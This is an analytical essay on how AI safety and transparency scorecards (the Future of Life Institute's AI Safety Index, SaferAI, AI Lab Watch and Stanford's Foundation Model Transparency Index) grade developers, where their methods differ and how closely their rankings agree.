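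Readers who try to reproduce the ranking from the letter grades will sometimes get it wrong, because the institute leaves the decimals behind those grades out of its score table. Alibaba Cloud's letters average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57, but Z.ai ranks 0.01 points higher once the decimals are counted. The institute also reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+. A C+ covers any score from 2.3 up to 2.7, so OpenAI's lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.4 points. An F is even less precise, since it covers everything below 0.7.

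### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, and the institute marked the change with a downward arrow. The underlying score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, which took it below the 2.3 boundary for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

OpenAI's overall grade changed only slightly, but its grades in individual domains changed more. They fell in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. Readers can learn more about OpenAI's testing from its drop from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment than from its overall grade.

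OpenAI was about 0.02 points short of an overall C+ in July, and a single reviewer could have made the difference. If one of the three reviewers in a domain had raised OpenAI's grade from C+ to B-, its overall score would have risen by 0.4 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.022 points, about the amount it needed.

The panel also changed between editions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, graded the December edition but not the July one, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. The institute accurately calls the panel largely unchanged, but replacing two reviewers with one could easily move a score by 0.03 even if OpenAI had done nothing differently. The institute also added two indicators to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't separate the effects of the new panel and indicators from those of changes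 at OpenAI.

Changes in the panel affect comparisons over time more than comparisons between companies. If a strict reviewer grades every company in a domain, all their scores fall and the order stays much the same. For a similar reason, scores in different domains are hard to compare. Existential Safety has the lowest grades in the Index, and companies may well deserve them, but its reviewers may not have been the same people who graded Information Sharing.

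### What expert judgement adds

Reviewers can respond to facts that nobody anticipated when choosing the indicators. Current Harms has nine indicators, four of which are benchmarks or groups of benchmarks. If all nine had equal weight, the safety incidents indicator would make up one ninth of the domain and one fifty-fourth of the total, so the difference between an A and an F on it would change a company's overall score by only 0.07. But a reviewer who thinks the reports about Grok justify an F for the whole domain can give one, whatever Grok's benchmark scores are.

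Judgement also makes the Index harder to game. An expert can ignore an invented risk tolerance that would earn points under SaferAI's fixed weights.

But reviewers can also be more generous than a rubric would allow. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, yet both received a D- for Safety Frameworks. The institute says reviewers raised both grades slightly because the companies have dedicated safety teams. It also mentions credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. The extra credit for safety teams is defensible because they are relevant to how a company governs risk, but SaferAI would have had nothing to score without a published framework.

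The panel can also use its judgement to penalise a broken promise more heavily than it would be under SaferAI's weights. A reviewer could decide that dropping a commitment to halt development ruins the whole framework. But Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the edition that criticised the company for weakening its pause commitment. Reviewers may have thought that the framework's more detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review made up for the loss. The numerical score may also have risen only slightly, since a change from 2.69 to 2.70 is enough for a higher letter grade.

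### What readers cannot check

The institute acknowledges that letting experts use their own judgement to weight the indicators in each domain is inherently in tension with keeping grades fully consistent across reviewers and domains. It adds that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably influence their judgements.

Two reviewers can agree on every fact and still give very different grades. Suppose both think a company deserves a B for its own testing and an F for letting outsiders check it. One gives the company's own testing 80% of the weight and arrives at 2.4, about a C+. The other gives it 40% and arrives at 1.2, about a D. If both published their weights, readers could see that they disagree about how much each area matters.

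The average doesn't show how much the reviewers disagree. A company gets a 2.0 if three reviewers each give it a C, but also if they give it an A, a C and an F. A reader could be fairly confident in the grade if the reviewers agreed, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether they did.

Readers can sometimes infer from the published numbers that reviewers disagreed. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in Information Sharing. If every reviewer had given it an F in those five, its overall score would have been below 0.17. Its score was 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it a better grade in at least two of the five domains.

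Reviewers also disagreed in their written comments about how to treat missing evidence. In Governance and Accountability, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. The institute lets each reviewer decide how to treat such gaps, and a reviewer who counts a company's silence as a failure will give a lower grade than one who gives it credit for the absence of scandals.

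Errors in the index are also harder to find. SaferAI publishes its scoring in detail, so outsiders can spot its inconsistent peer ceilings. If the institute made a similar mistake when averaging its reviewers' grades, outsiders couldn't detect it.

Companies also cannot calculate how much a change would raise their scores. The institute tells them they can improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort" and lists recommendations for each. Some are demanding, such as asking Anthropic to reverse the weakening of its pause commitment. Anthropic could calculate how many points this would earn if the Index used fixed weights, but the gain depends on who grades the domain and what they consider important.

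Some confidentiality is reasonable, because professors whose names appear beside their grades may be reluctant to fail a company that gives their students jobs or access to models. But the institute could publish the exact domain scores, the number of reviewers and the highest and lowest grades without naming anyone. In a domain with only three reviewers, even anonymous grades might reveal who gave them, though the exact average would be safer to publish.

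Fixed weights also have drawbacks, and readers may disagree with them as much as with a reviewer's judgement. Their main advantage is that readers can see where they disagree and substitute other numbers. The Future of Life Institute has used both approaches. For the July 2025 edition of its index, it took the safety framework grades from SaferAI. It now uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but has the panel do the scoring.

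*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria. Readers could then see where a framework is strong or weak, while experts would still use their judgement on each criterion. The paper suggests applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts usually grade separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own grades. This process would show whether reviewers differ because one of them missed something or because they have different values, but it would take more of the volunteers' time. A rubric for safety frameworks would also cover only one of the Index's six domains.

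### Mistakes in the July 2026 report

The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 a C+ in the text of its results but a C in the score table. The C is almost certainly correct, because 2.28 is below the boundary for a C+ and the institute's website also lists a C. The C+ may be left over from the previous edition.

Another of the institute's statements, that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, is true but misleading. The best grade in that domain is a D+, but a reader would naturally assume that at least one company had earned a C-. The institute repeats the statement on its website and in its two-page summary.

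Smaller errors include a sentence that refers to eight companies but lists nine, which the institute corrected on its website. The website, however, describes a scale with only whole letters next to grades such as C+ and D-. In the full report, the definition of Governance and Accountability covers how openly companies share information and how they talk about legislation, which are topics from a different domain.

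The institute also makes some comments sound more widely shared than they were. In its key findings, it reports that panelists judged safety efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to be "entirely inadequate". In the detailed findings, those words come from one reviewer, who called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute also reports in its key findings that "reviewers" thought companies' weakened pledges have undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but the detailed findings attribute this view to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. Others may have agreed, but readers cannot see the individual grades and depend on these comments to learn what the panel thought.

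None of these mistakes appears to change a score. Each company gets six domain grades, and reviewers don't have to grade dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation or uplift trials separately. But some of the confusion has reached the press. Axios reported that the reviewers "assigned grades across 37 indicators", which suggests a separate grade for each one. The two-page summary has similar wording, which would explain the misunderstanding.

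## Counting disclosures: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies make public. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that its developer and other companies can use to build many products. Researchers from Stanford and other universities ask the same 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer, and the developer's score is the number of yes answers. Unlike the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, the researchers cannot give one answer more weight than another.

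### The first two editions

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced the method in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). They wanted to encourage companies to share more about their models and to track whether the industry was becoming more open. They collected public information on ten companies, scored it against 100 indicators and let the companies dispute the results. The average score was 37 out of 100. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the highest scores were between 47 and 54 and the lowest was 12. At least one company earned the point on 82 of the indicators, so most of them were achievable.

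The first edition measured what researchers could find. For the second, the team asked companies to write reports that addressed every indicator, so the scores also reflected what companies were willing to reveal when asked. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 of the 19 developers contacted submitted reports, and the average score rose to 58. Much of the rise came from the new procedure, because companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

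### How the 2025 edition works

Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55, and made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. The table shows what the indicators cover and how 13 companies scored.

| Part | Subjects | Indicators | Average points | Lowest and highest |
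|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Training data, computing resources, training methods, cost | 34 | 9.2 | 0 and 34 |
| Model | Basic properties, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 and 28 |
| Downstream | Use, effects, monitoring, usage policies, accountability | 36 | 17.8 | 7 and 33 |

Each indicator has a short definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer. In 2025, the team made some of the old indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by writing that its language model was capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

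Companies were less willing to take part than in 2024. Of the 23 the team contacted, only seven submitted reports. The team wrote reports for six more, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from what those companies had already published. It also had an AI agent search for the same information. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found something the researchers had missed, and on eight it missed something they had found. Some of what the agent found was irrelevant, so people checked all of it. But the comparison shows that a careful human search can easily miss things a company has disclosed.

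Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its provisional scores and had a week to give a first response. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. This stage accounted for nearly a quarter of the final average score, so companies that did not reply missed a chance to gain points.

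The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. Part of the gap may exist because secretive companies are less likely to write reports. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on publicly visible facts, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, which suggests that writing a report raises a company's score considerably, even if its ordinary publications are no better than a competitor's.

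### Whether transparency fell in 2025

Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, said the average score fell from 58 to 40, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The exact 2025 average was 40.69, so the fall was about 17 points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, rounds the average to 41. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28 in one passage, but the average is correct only if the scores are 46 and 31, as they report elsewhere.

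The average score fell mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. Nine companies were in both editions, and their average fell only about 6 points, from 55 to 49. Seven of them scored lower and two, IBM and Writer, scored much higher. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 points in 2024. The four that joined averaged 21.5, and none of them had written its own report.

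Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the questions also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the two averages. A company could have published as much in 2025 as in 2024 and still lost points because the team had raised its standards.

Companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes), but it gave no figure for the new one. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI also explained how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and how it warns, suspends or bans users, but its card for o3 has far less about enforcement.

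But a lost point doesn't always mean a company has become more secretive about the same kind of product. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship changed from a model anyone could download to one customers could only use online. Wan and colleagues give examples of such changes but no average for the nine unchanged indicators, which would be the fairest measure of the trend.

### What a system card can earn

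The team accepts system cards as evidence, along with company websites, research papers and other official documents. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the team gives Anthropic the point for data acquisition methods, which requires a company to disclose how it obtained the data it used to build its model. As evidence, the team quotes a passage from the Claude 4 card that lists public internet data, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who opted in and data that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic did not have to reveal how much data came from each source, because other indicators cover the largest sources of each kind.

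The indicators on risks and safeguards are closer to the main purpose of a system card. The next table lists six of them, with two from the same part of the index that every company satisfied. Mitigations here are safeguards that a developer adds late in training, for example by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

| Indicator | What the company has to disclose | Companies that earned the point |
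|---|---|---|
| Risks evaluation | Results of risk tests done before release, published at release | 4 of 13 |
| Reproducible risks evaluation | Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 1 |
| Mitigations taxonomy | Which mitigations it used | 8 |
| Mitigations mapped to risks | Which risk each mitigation addresses | 5 |
| Mitigations efficacy | The measured effect of the mitigations | 3 |
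| Reproducible mitigations evaluation | Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the measurement | 0 |
| Change log | A record of changes to the model | 13 |
| Terms of use | The conditions for using the model | 13 |

Suppose a developer writes in its card that it trained a model to refuse certain requests. This disclosure counts toward the mitigations taxonomy. If the developer explains that the training is meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons, it can also earn the point for linking mitigations to risks. To earn the efficacy point, it must measure the training's effect, for instance by comparing how often the model gives dangerous answers with and without the training. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the efficacy point.

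The efficacy indicator sets no minimum result. A developer whose refusal training stopped half of all dangerous answers could satisfy it, and so could one whose training stopped nearly all of them. This fits the purpose of the index, since both would have told the public how well their safeguards worked. But a reader who sees the point without the result knows only that the developer measured how well its safeguards worked.

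IBM and Anthropic each got one point for risks evaluation. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 covered both biological weapons and cyberattacks. IBM's entry has seven scores, between 0.81 and 0.87, for categories such as deception, violence and leaks of personal information, but none specifically for biological weapons or cyberattacks. IBM's scores are also labelled as results for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the company's flagship model.

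Google received no credit for this indicator, even though its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported tests on biology and hacking. The reason may be timing, since a company has to publish its results when it releases the model. Under a yes-or-no rule, a developer whose detailed card misses one condition gets the same score as a developer that published no card.

### The case for and against equal weights

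One argument for weighting every indicator equally is that readers want transparency for different reasons. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained on copyrighted books, a climate researcher may need data on its energy use, and a safety researcher may look for its biology tests. Unequal weights would favour some of these readers over others.

The team publishes each company's report with scores and reasons, so readers can apply their own weights, as they can with SaferAI's ratings. A reader who cares only about safety can count only the ten indicators on risks and mitigations. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI earned seven points on those ten indicators and Writer earned four.

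Companies benefit too, because they can see what would earn another point. IBM followed the format of the team's example answers in almost every disclosure, and its score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95. Some of the increase may reflect skill at filling in the form, but IBM also published information that no other company did, including the sources of its licensed training data.

However, weighting indicators equally does not weight subjects equally. The index has 20 indicators on training data, nine on computing resources and five on risks. Training data therefore counts four times as much as risks, although nobody has to argue that it is four times as important. Splitting a question in two gives its subject more weight, and merging two questions gives it less. Wan and colleagues did both when they revised the index.

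Companies' scores also vary most on the upstream indicators, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the part that includes risks and safeguards. A company that is open about its data and computing resources can easily outrank one with a much better system card. The average score could also fall in a year when system cards improved, because risks and mitigations account for only ten of the 100 points.

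A company can also earn a point while disclosing very little. In 2023, it could earn the point for copyright status with an incomplete but meaningful breakdown of its data, according to the scoring notes reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*. Since 2025, a company can also earn some points by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming whoever does. This rule is fair to a developer that rents its computers and cannot measure their energy use, but it means that readers don't always get the facts from a company with a high score. Writer earned all five points for usage data, although it said it lacked key information from the businesses that deploy its models, and no company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

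Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, but the index has no way to credit them. For example, a developer that withholds the code and prompts for a biology test because they are dangerous gets a zero for reproducibility, the same as a developer that never ran the test. Google also gets a zero for not disclosing how much computing it used. It says competitors could combine the figure with other details to work out its methods, a reason readers may find less persuasive.

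Equal weights are reasonable for measuring openness in general. For safety, the ten separate scores on risks and mitigations are more useful than the total, but they still show only whether a company reported something, not how well it supported its conclusions.

### Standards for reporting a single test

NTIA's *AI system disclosures*, a government report, argues that standard, regular disclosures hold companies accountable better than disclosures in whatever form a company prefers. A standard for reporting tests can be much more detailed than a general index. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria in six categories, covering what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected its decisions. The Stanford team's index has one yes-or-no question about whether a company published its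 risk tests at release, and chemical and biological tests are only part of what that question covers.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies on STREAM. They added sample answers to show developers what exemplary reporting looks like. Developers can use the criteria while writing a card, and outsiders can use them to judge it. Bommasani helped write both STREAM and the Stanford index, so the two attempts to define good disclosure are not entirely separate.

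*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* applied the STREAM criteria to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had gaps and were weakest on examples of test questions and on how the developer elicited the model's answers. Without examples, outsiders can't tell whether a test resembles the work of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman had already complained about elicitation in the same cards. The cards predate STREAM, so the gaps do not show that any of the developers ignored it.

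The comparison also covers only three cards, which were among the most detailed of the time, and most developers published less. A card with many uplift trials and expert interviews would get little credit under the first version of STREAM, because the criteria apply only to benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM as testing methods improve.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades the quality of another kind of disclosure, the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires, using a framework based on quality management in software development. Of the five published summaries it graded, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed, while the Swiss AI project's, for Apertus, got the top grade throughout. In March 2026 the researchers could find no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.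 Penalties under the law did not begin until August 2026. Wan and colleagues had predicted that the law would make companies more open about training data from 2026. The early results suggest that small teams can comply, but they do not show that the largest developers will.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more flexible format for reporting all kinds of AI tests. It combines what developers report, data from individual test runs and descriptions of the benchmarks, so that researchers can monitor reporting across many models. The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, explains that the cards treat each published result as a claim and each empty field as a claim the developer has not made. Typical gaps include the prompts, the settings used to generate answers and the identity of the tester. Because the format is not a pass-or-fail checklist, it avoids adding unlike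 things together, and readers can see exactly what is missing. But a developer that leaves most fields empty gets no low score for journalists to report, so it may feel less pressure to fill them in.

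## How developers ranked and where the scorecards disagree

Anthropic comes first in every safety rating in the table below, and OpenAI comes second in most of those published since 2025. The raters disagree more about the companies ranked below these two. On 17 July 2025, for example, SaferAI ranked Meta one place above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute ranked Meta two places below Google DeepMind.

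The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies, and the July 2026 edition covered nine. Chow reported SaferAI's first results, which covered six companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later scored twelve. The table does not include SaferAI's July 2026 update. The percentages from AI Lab Watch (2025) date from 13 July 2025. Each rater uses its own scale, so readers can compare the companies' rankings across raters but not their scores.

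| Rater | Date | Scale | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | December 2024 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.13, Google DeepMind 1.55, OpenAI 1.32, Z.ai 1.11, xAI 0.75, Meta 0.65 |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2025 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23, Meta 1.06, Z.ai 0.62, DeepSeek 0.37 |
| Future of Life Institute | December 2025 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31, Google DeepMind 2.08, xAI 1.17, Z.ai 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02, Alibaba Cloud 0.98 |
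| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33 |
| SaferAI | October 2024 | 0 to 5 | Anthropic first; OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak"; Meta and Mistral "very weak"; xAI last with 0 |
| SaferAI | July 2025 | Per cent | Anthropic 35, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20, xAI 18 |
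| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | Per cent | Anthropic 34, OpenAI 33, G42 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18, Amazon 18, xAI 16, NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10, Cohere 8 |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | Per cent | Anthropic 27, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17, Meta 5, xAI 3, Microsoft 3, DeepSeek 1 |
| Stanford CRFM | December 2025 | Points out of 100 | Selected scores: IBM 95, Writer 72, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 |

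The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in the last row, has different leaders because it gives so many points for openness about subjects such as training data. None of the safety ratings covers IBM or Writer. The Transparency Index ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in the same order as that month's AI Safety Index.

Most scores in the AI Safety Index rose sharply between the first two editions, with OpenAI gaining 0.78 points and Anthropic 0.51. But the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and changed many of them, so the companies may not have improved that much. It has kept the indicators more stable since then, and Anthropic's score has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67.

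### Anthropic and OpenAI at the top

Anthropic's first place in the July 2026 Index does not depend much on the weights. It led in five of the six domains, all but Risk Assessment, where OpenAI scored 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic's C+ in that domain means it scored at least 2.3, so OpenAI was ahead by at most 0.24 points.

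Anthropic's overall lead was 0.38 points, which adds up to 2.28 points over six domains. Since it lost up to 0.24 points in Risk Assessment, it must have led by up to 2.52 points in the other five, or about 0.50 each. Let *w* be the weight of Risk Assessment, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if

0.24*w* > 0.50(1 − *w*),

which requires *w* to be more than about two thirds. If OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment was smaller than 0.24, the weight would have to be even higher. Anthropic's lead in SaferAI's ratings is much less secure, since it is only one or two percentage points.

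OpenAI rose from third in the first AI Safety Index, 0.23 points behind Google DeepMind, to second seven months later, 0.34 points ahead. In its press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the institute credited OpenAI with publishing its whistleblowing policy, describing its outside tests in more detail and answering the institute's survey, which OpenAI had declined to do for the first index.

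OpenAI also benefited from a change in the tests. Its Current Harms score rose from 1.68 to a B, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C+. This accounts for at least 0.19 points of the 0.57-point swing between the two companies. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's models were particularly easy to jailbreak and that Google DeepMind's had the strongest defences. For the second edition, it dropped the two jailbreaking leaderboards behind that comparison and used other security tests. OpenAI's newer models may also have been safer, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from each change.

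Stein-Perlman still ranked Google DeepMind second in July 2025. AI Lab Watch scored OpenAI higher than Google DeepMind on risk assessment, misuse prevention and sharing information about risks, the categories closest to the contents of a system card. Google DeepMind more than made up the difference with higher scores on safety research (56% to 37%) and planning (26% to 0%). On risk assessment alone, Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic 44%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 29%. The institute's panel ranked the three in the same order when grading roughly the same thing, giving them 2.5, 2.2 and 1.8 points.

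### Meta's rise and xAI's fall in July 2026

Meta went from sixth to fourth in the July 2026 Index, and xAI went from fourth to seventh. These moves look larger than they were because the companies in the middle had been almost tied. In the December ranking, xAI was fourth, Z.ai fifth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025), but only 0.07 points separated xAI from Meta.

Meta rose to fourth in July mainly because xAI and Z.ai fell. It gained 0.22 points, but its December score of 1.10 would still have placed it fourth, ahead of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI. xAI lost 0.52 points. DeepSeek lost 0.55 but dropped only one place, from seventh to eighth.

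One reason for the changes was the Future of Life Institute's survey. xAI answered it for the December edition but Meta did not, and the reverse was true in July 2026. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, and the answers also provide evidence for other domains, especially about whistleblowing.

xAI's grade for Information Sharing fell from C to D, and its grade for Governance and Accountability fell from D to F. Given the range of scores that each letter covers, these two domains account for between 0.17 and 0.43 points of its 0.52-point fall. Meta's grade for Information Sharing rose from D- to D+, which was worth between 0.05 and 0.17 points. Neither company's gain or loss in these domains comes only from the survey, since reviewers also consider published documents and public statements. But a company can change its rank partly by answering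 or ignoring a questionnaire, without changing how it tests its models.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and its scorecard listed no progress by the company since the last edition. The institute credited Meta with a safety framework that described risks and how they could arise in more detail. Meta's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from D+ to C-, but its grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D-.

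The survey had probably affected the ranking before, in the 2024 edition. Only xAI and Z.ai gave substantial answers, and the Future of Life Institute took one step off the transparency grade of any company that chose not to take part. xAI and Z.ai both got a C for transparency, the highest grade in that domain, while Anthropic got a D+. One step in one domain changes the overall score by only about 0.05 points, but that would have been enough to reverse the order of xAI, Z.ai and Meta in some later editions.

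### Why SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20% in July 2025. Meta scored higher because of its risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model could cause harm. For example, Meta describes how a model could break into a well-protected company network on its own.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) published SaferAI's scores for the individual criteria in this part of the rating. Meta got 69% for risk modelling and Google DeepMind got 25%. Risk modelling makes up 40% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so the difference was worth

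0.25 × 0.40 × (69 − 25) = 4.4 percentage points.

Meta led Google DeepMind by only two points overall, and would have trailed by about two if it had only matched Google DeepMind's score on risk modelling. Much of the risk-modelling gap came from one criterion, whether the company precisely defines its method for modelling risks. Meta got 75% on it and Google DeepMind got 10%, a difference worth 1.8 points.

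In the later paper, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta only 41% for risk modelling, and Meta and Google DeepMind were almost level on risk identification as a whole, at 23% and 22%. Meta led Google DeepMind narrowly overall in both ratings, but this time its one-point lead came from higher scores on risk analysis and governance.

Google DeepMind's lead over Meta was larger in the AI Safety Index that July, at 0.70 points, and came from evidence that SaferAI does not use. Both companies got a D+ for Safety Frameworks, but Google DeepMind got a B for Information Sharing and Meta got a D, a difference that explains roughly half of the gap. Google DeepMind's better benchmark results and its published tests of dangerous capabilities explain most of the rest.

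Meta also finished behind xAI in the Index. The panel gave Meta 1.0 for Risk Assessment and xAI 0, but xAI had better grades for Information Sharing and for Governance and Accountability. Reviewers finished scoring before they could take into account that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. The Future of Life Institute noted this in its report, along with other recent events that the grades did not cover.

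Stelling and colleagues consider the different rankings complementary, because SaferAI rates explicit commitments while the other two scorecards also count research and system cards. This difference explains well why the scorecards disagreed over Meta and Google DeepMind in July 2025. It also means that the ratings provide no single answer to which company is safer.

### How closely the rankings agree

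SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rated five developers in July 2025. The table shows the five developers' ranks, with AI Lab Watch's ranks for comparison. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (exactly reversed).

| Developer | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | Difference (*d*) | *d*² | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
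| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With *n* = 5 companies, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7.

Five companies are too few to show much, although the agreement looks fairly strong. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with SaferAI's ranking, so a random ordering would agree this well about 12% of the time. The five are also not a random sample of developers, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the raters would order other companies.

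Small changes in the scores would also change the correlation a lot. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind two percentage points below Meta, and if their order had been reversed, the correlation would have been 0.9. It would also have been 0.9 if Meta had beaten xAI in the AI Safety Index, where Meta scored 0.17 points lower. With both changes, it would have been 1.

All of the positive correlation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the correlation is −0.5, though a figure based on the three remaining companies has almost no statistical meaning. Both raters put Anthropic first, OpenAI second, and Google DeepMind above xAI. They disagreed about Meta, which one rater placed above both Google DeepMind and xAI and the other placed below both.

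AI Lab Watch's ratings of the same five companies have a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's and 0.8 with the AI Safety Index's. All three rank Anthropic first and Google DeepMind above xAI. But the third scorecard adds no companies to the comparison, and it adds less independent evidence than it seems to because the raters rely on much of the same material.

### What the raters take from each other

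MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) described SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute as two monitoring bodies whose reports reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also presented SaferAI's ratings alongside its own in its newsletter that month. The institute had used SaferAI's assessment for one of its six domains, so the two sets of ratings are less independent than they may appear.

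The institute has used other raters' work in every edition:

| Edition | Work the institute used |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Foundation Model Transparency Index, as an indicator of transparency |
| July 2025 | SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks; AI Lab Watch's list of safety research |
| December 2025 | SaferAI's indicators, graded by the institute's own panel; AI Lab Watch's list, with additions |
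| July 2026 | SaferAI's indicators and evidence, graded by the panel; AI Lab Watch's list, with additions |

The institute discloses that it uses SaferAI's work, which saves its reviewers a lot of duplicated effort. SaferAI's staff have read the frameworks more closely than a volunteer panel could in a few weeks. But if SaferAI overlooks a commitment in a framework, the institute's reviewers may miss it too, and the two ratings can then agree because of the same omission.

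SaferAI also draws on AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues cite when they report that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. If Stein-Perlman had misread the test results, both scorecards would now contain the mistake, and a reader who compared them would think that a second rater had confirmed the finding.

Even when the raters don't borrow from each other, they read the same company documents, so a developer that exaggerates the quality of its tests in a system card could mislead both Stein-Perlman and the institute's panel.

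Raters' scores can correlate more strongly with each other than with actual safety. Suppose a company's score is the sum of its actual safety, an error that all raters share because they use the same evidence, and an error particular to one rater. Nobody has measured the variances of these three parts, but for illustration, assume they are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. Any two raters' scores would then have a correlation of (1 + 1) ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, but each rater's scores would have a correlation of only 1 ÷ √2.5 ≈ 0.63 with actual safety. Averaging the scores of many raters would remove their individual errors but not the shared one, so the correlation with actual safety could never rise above 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71.

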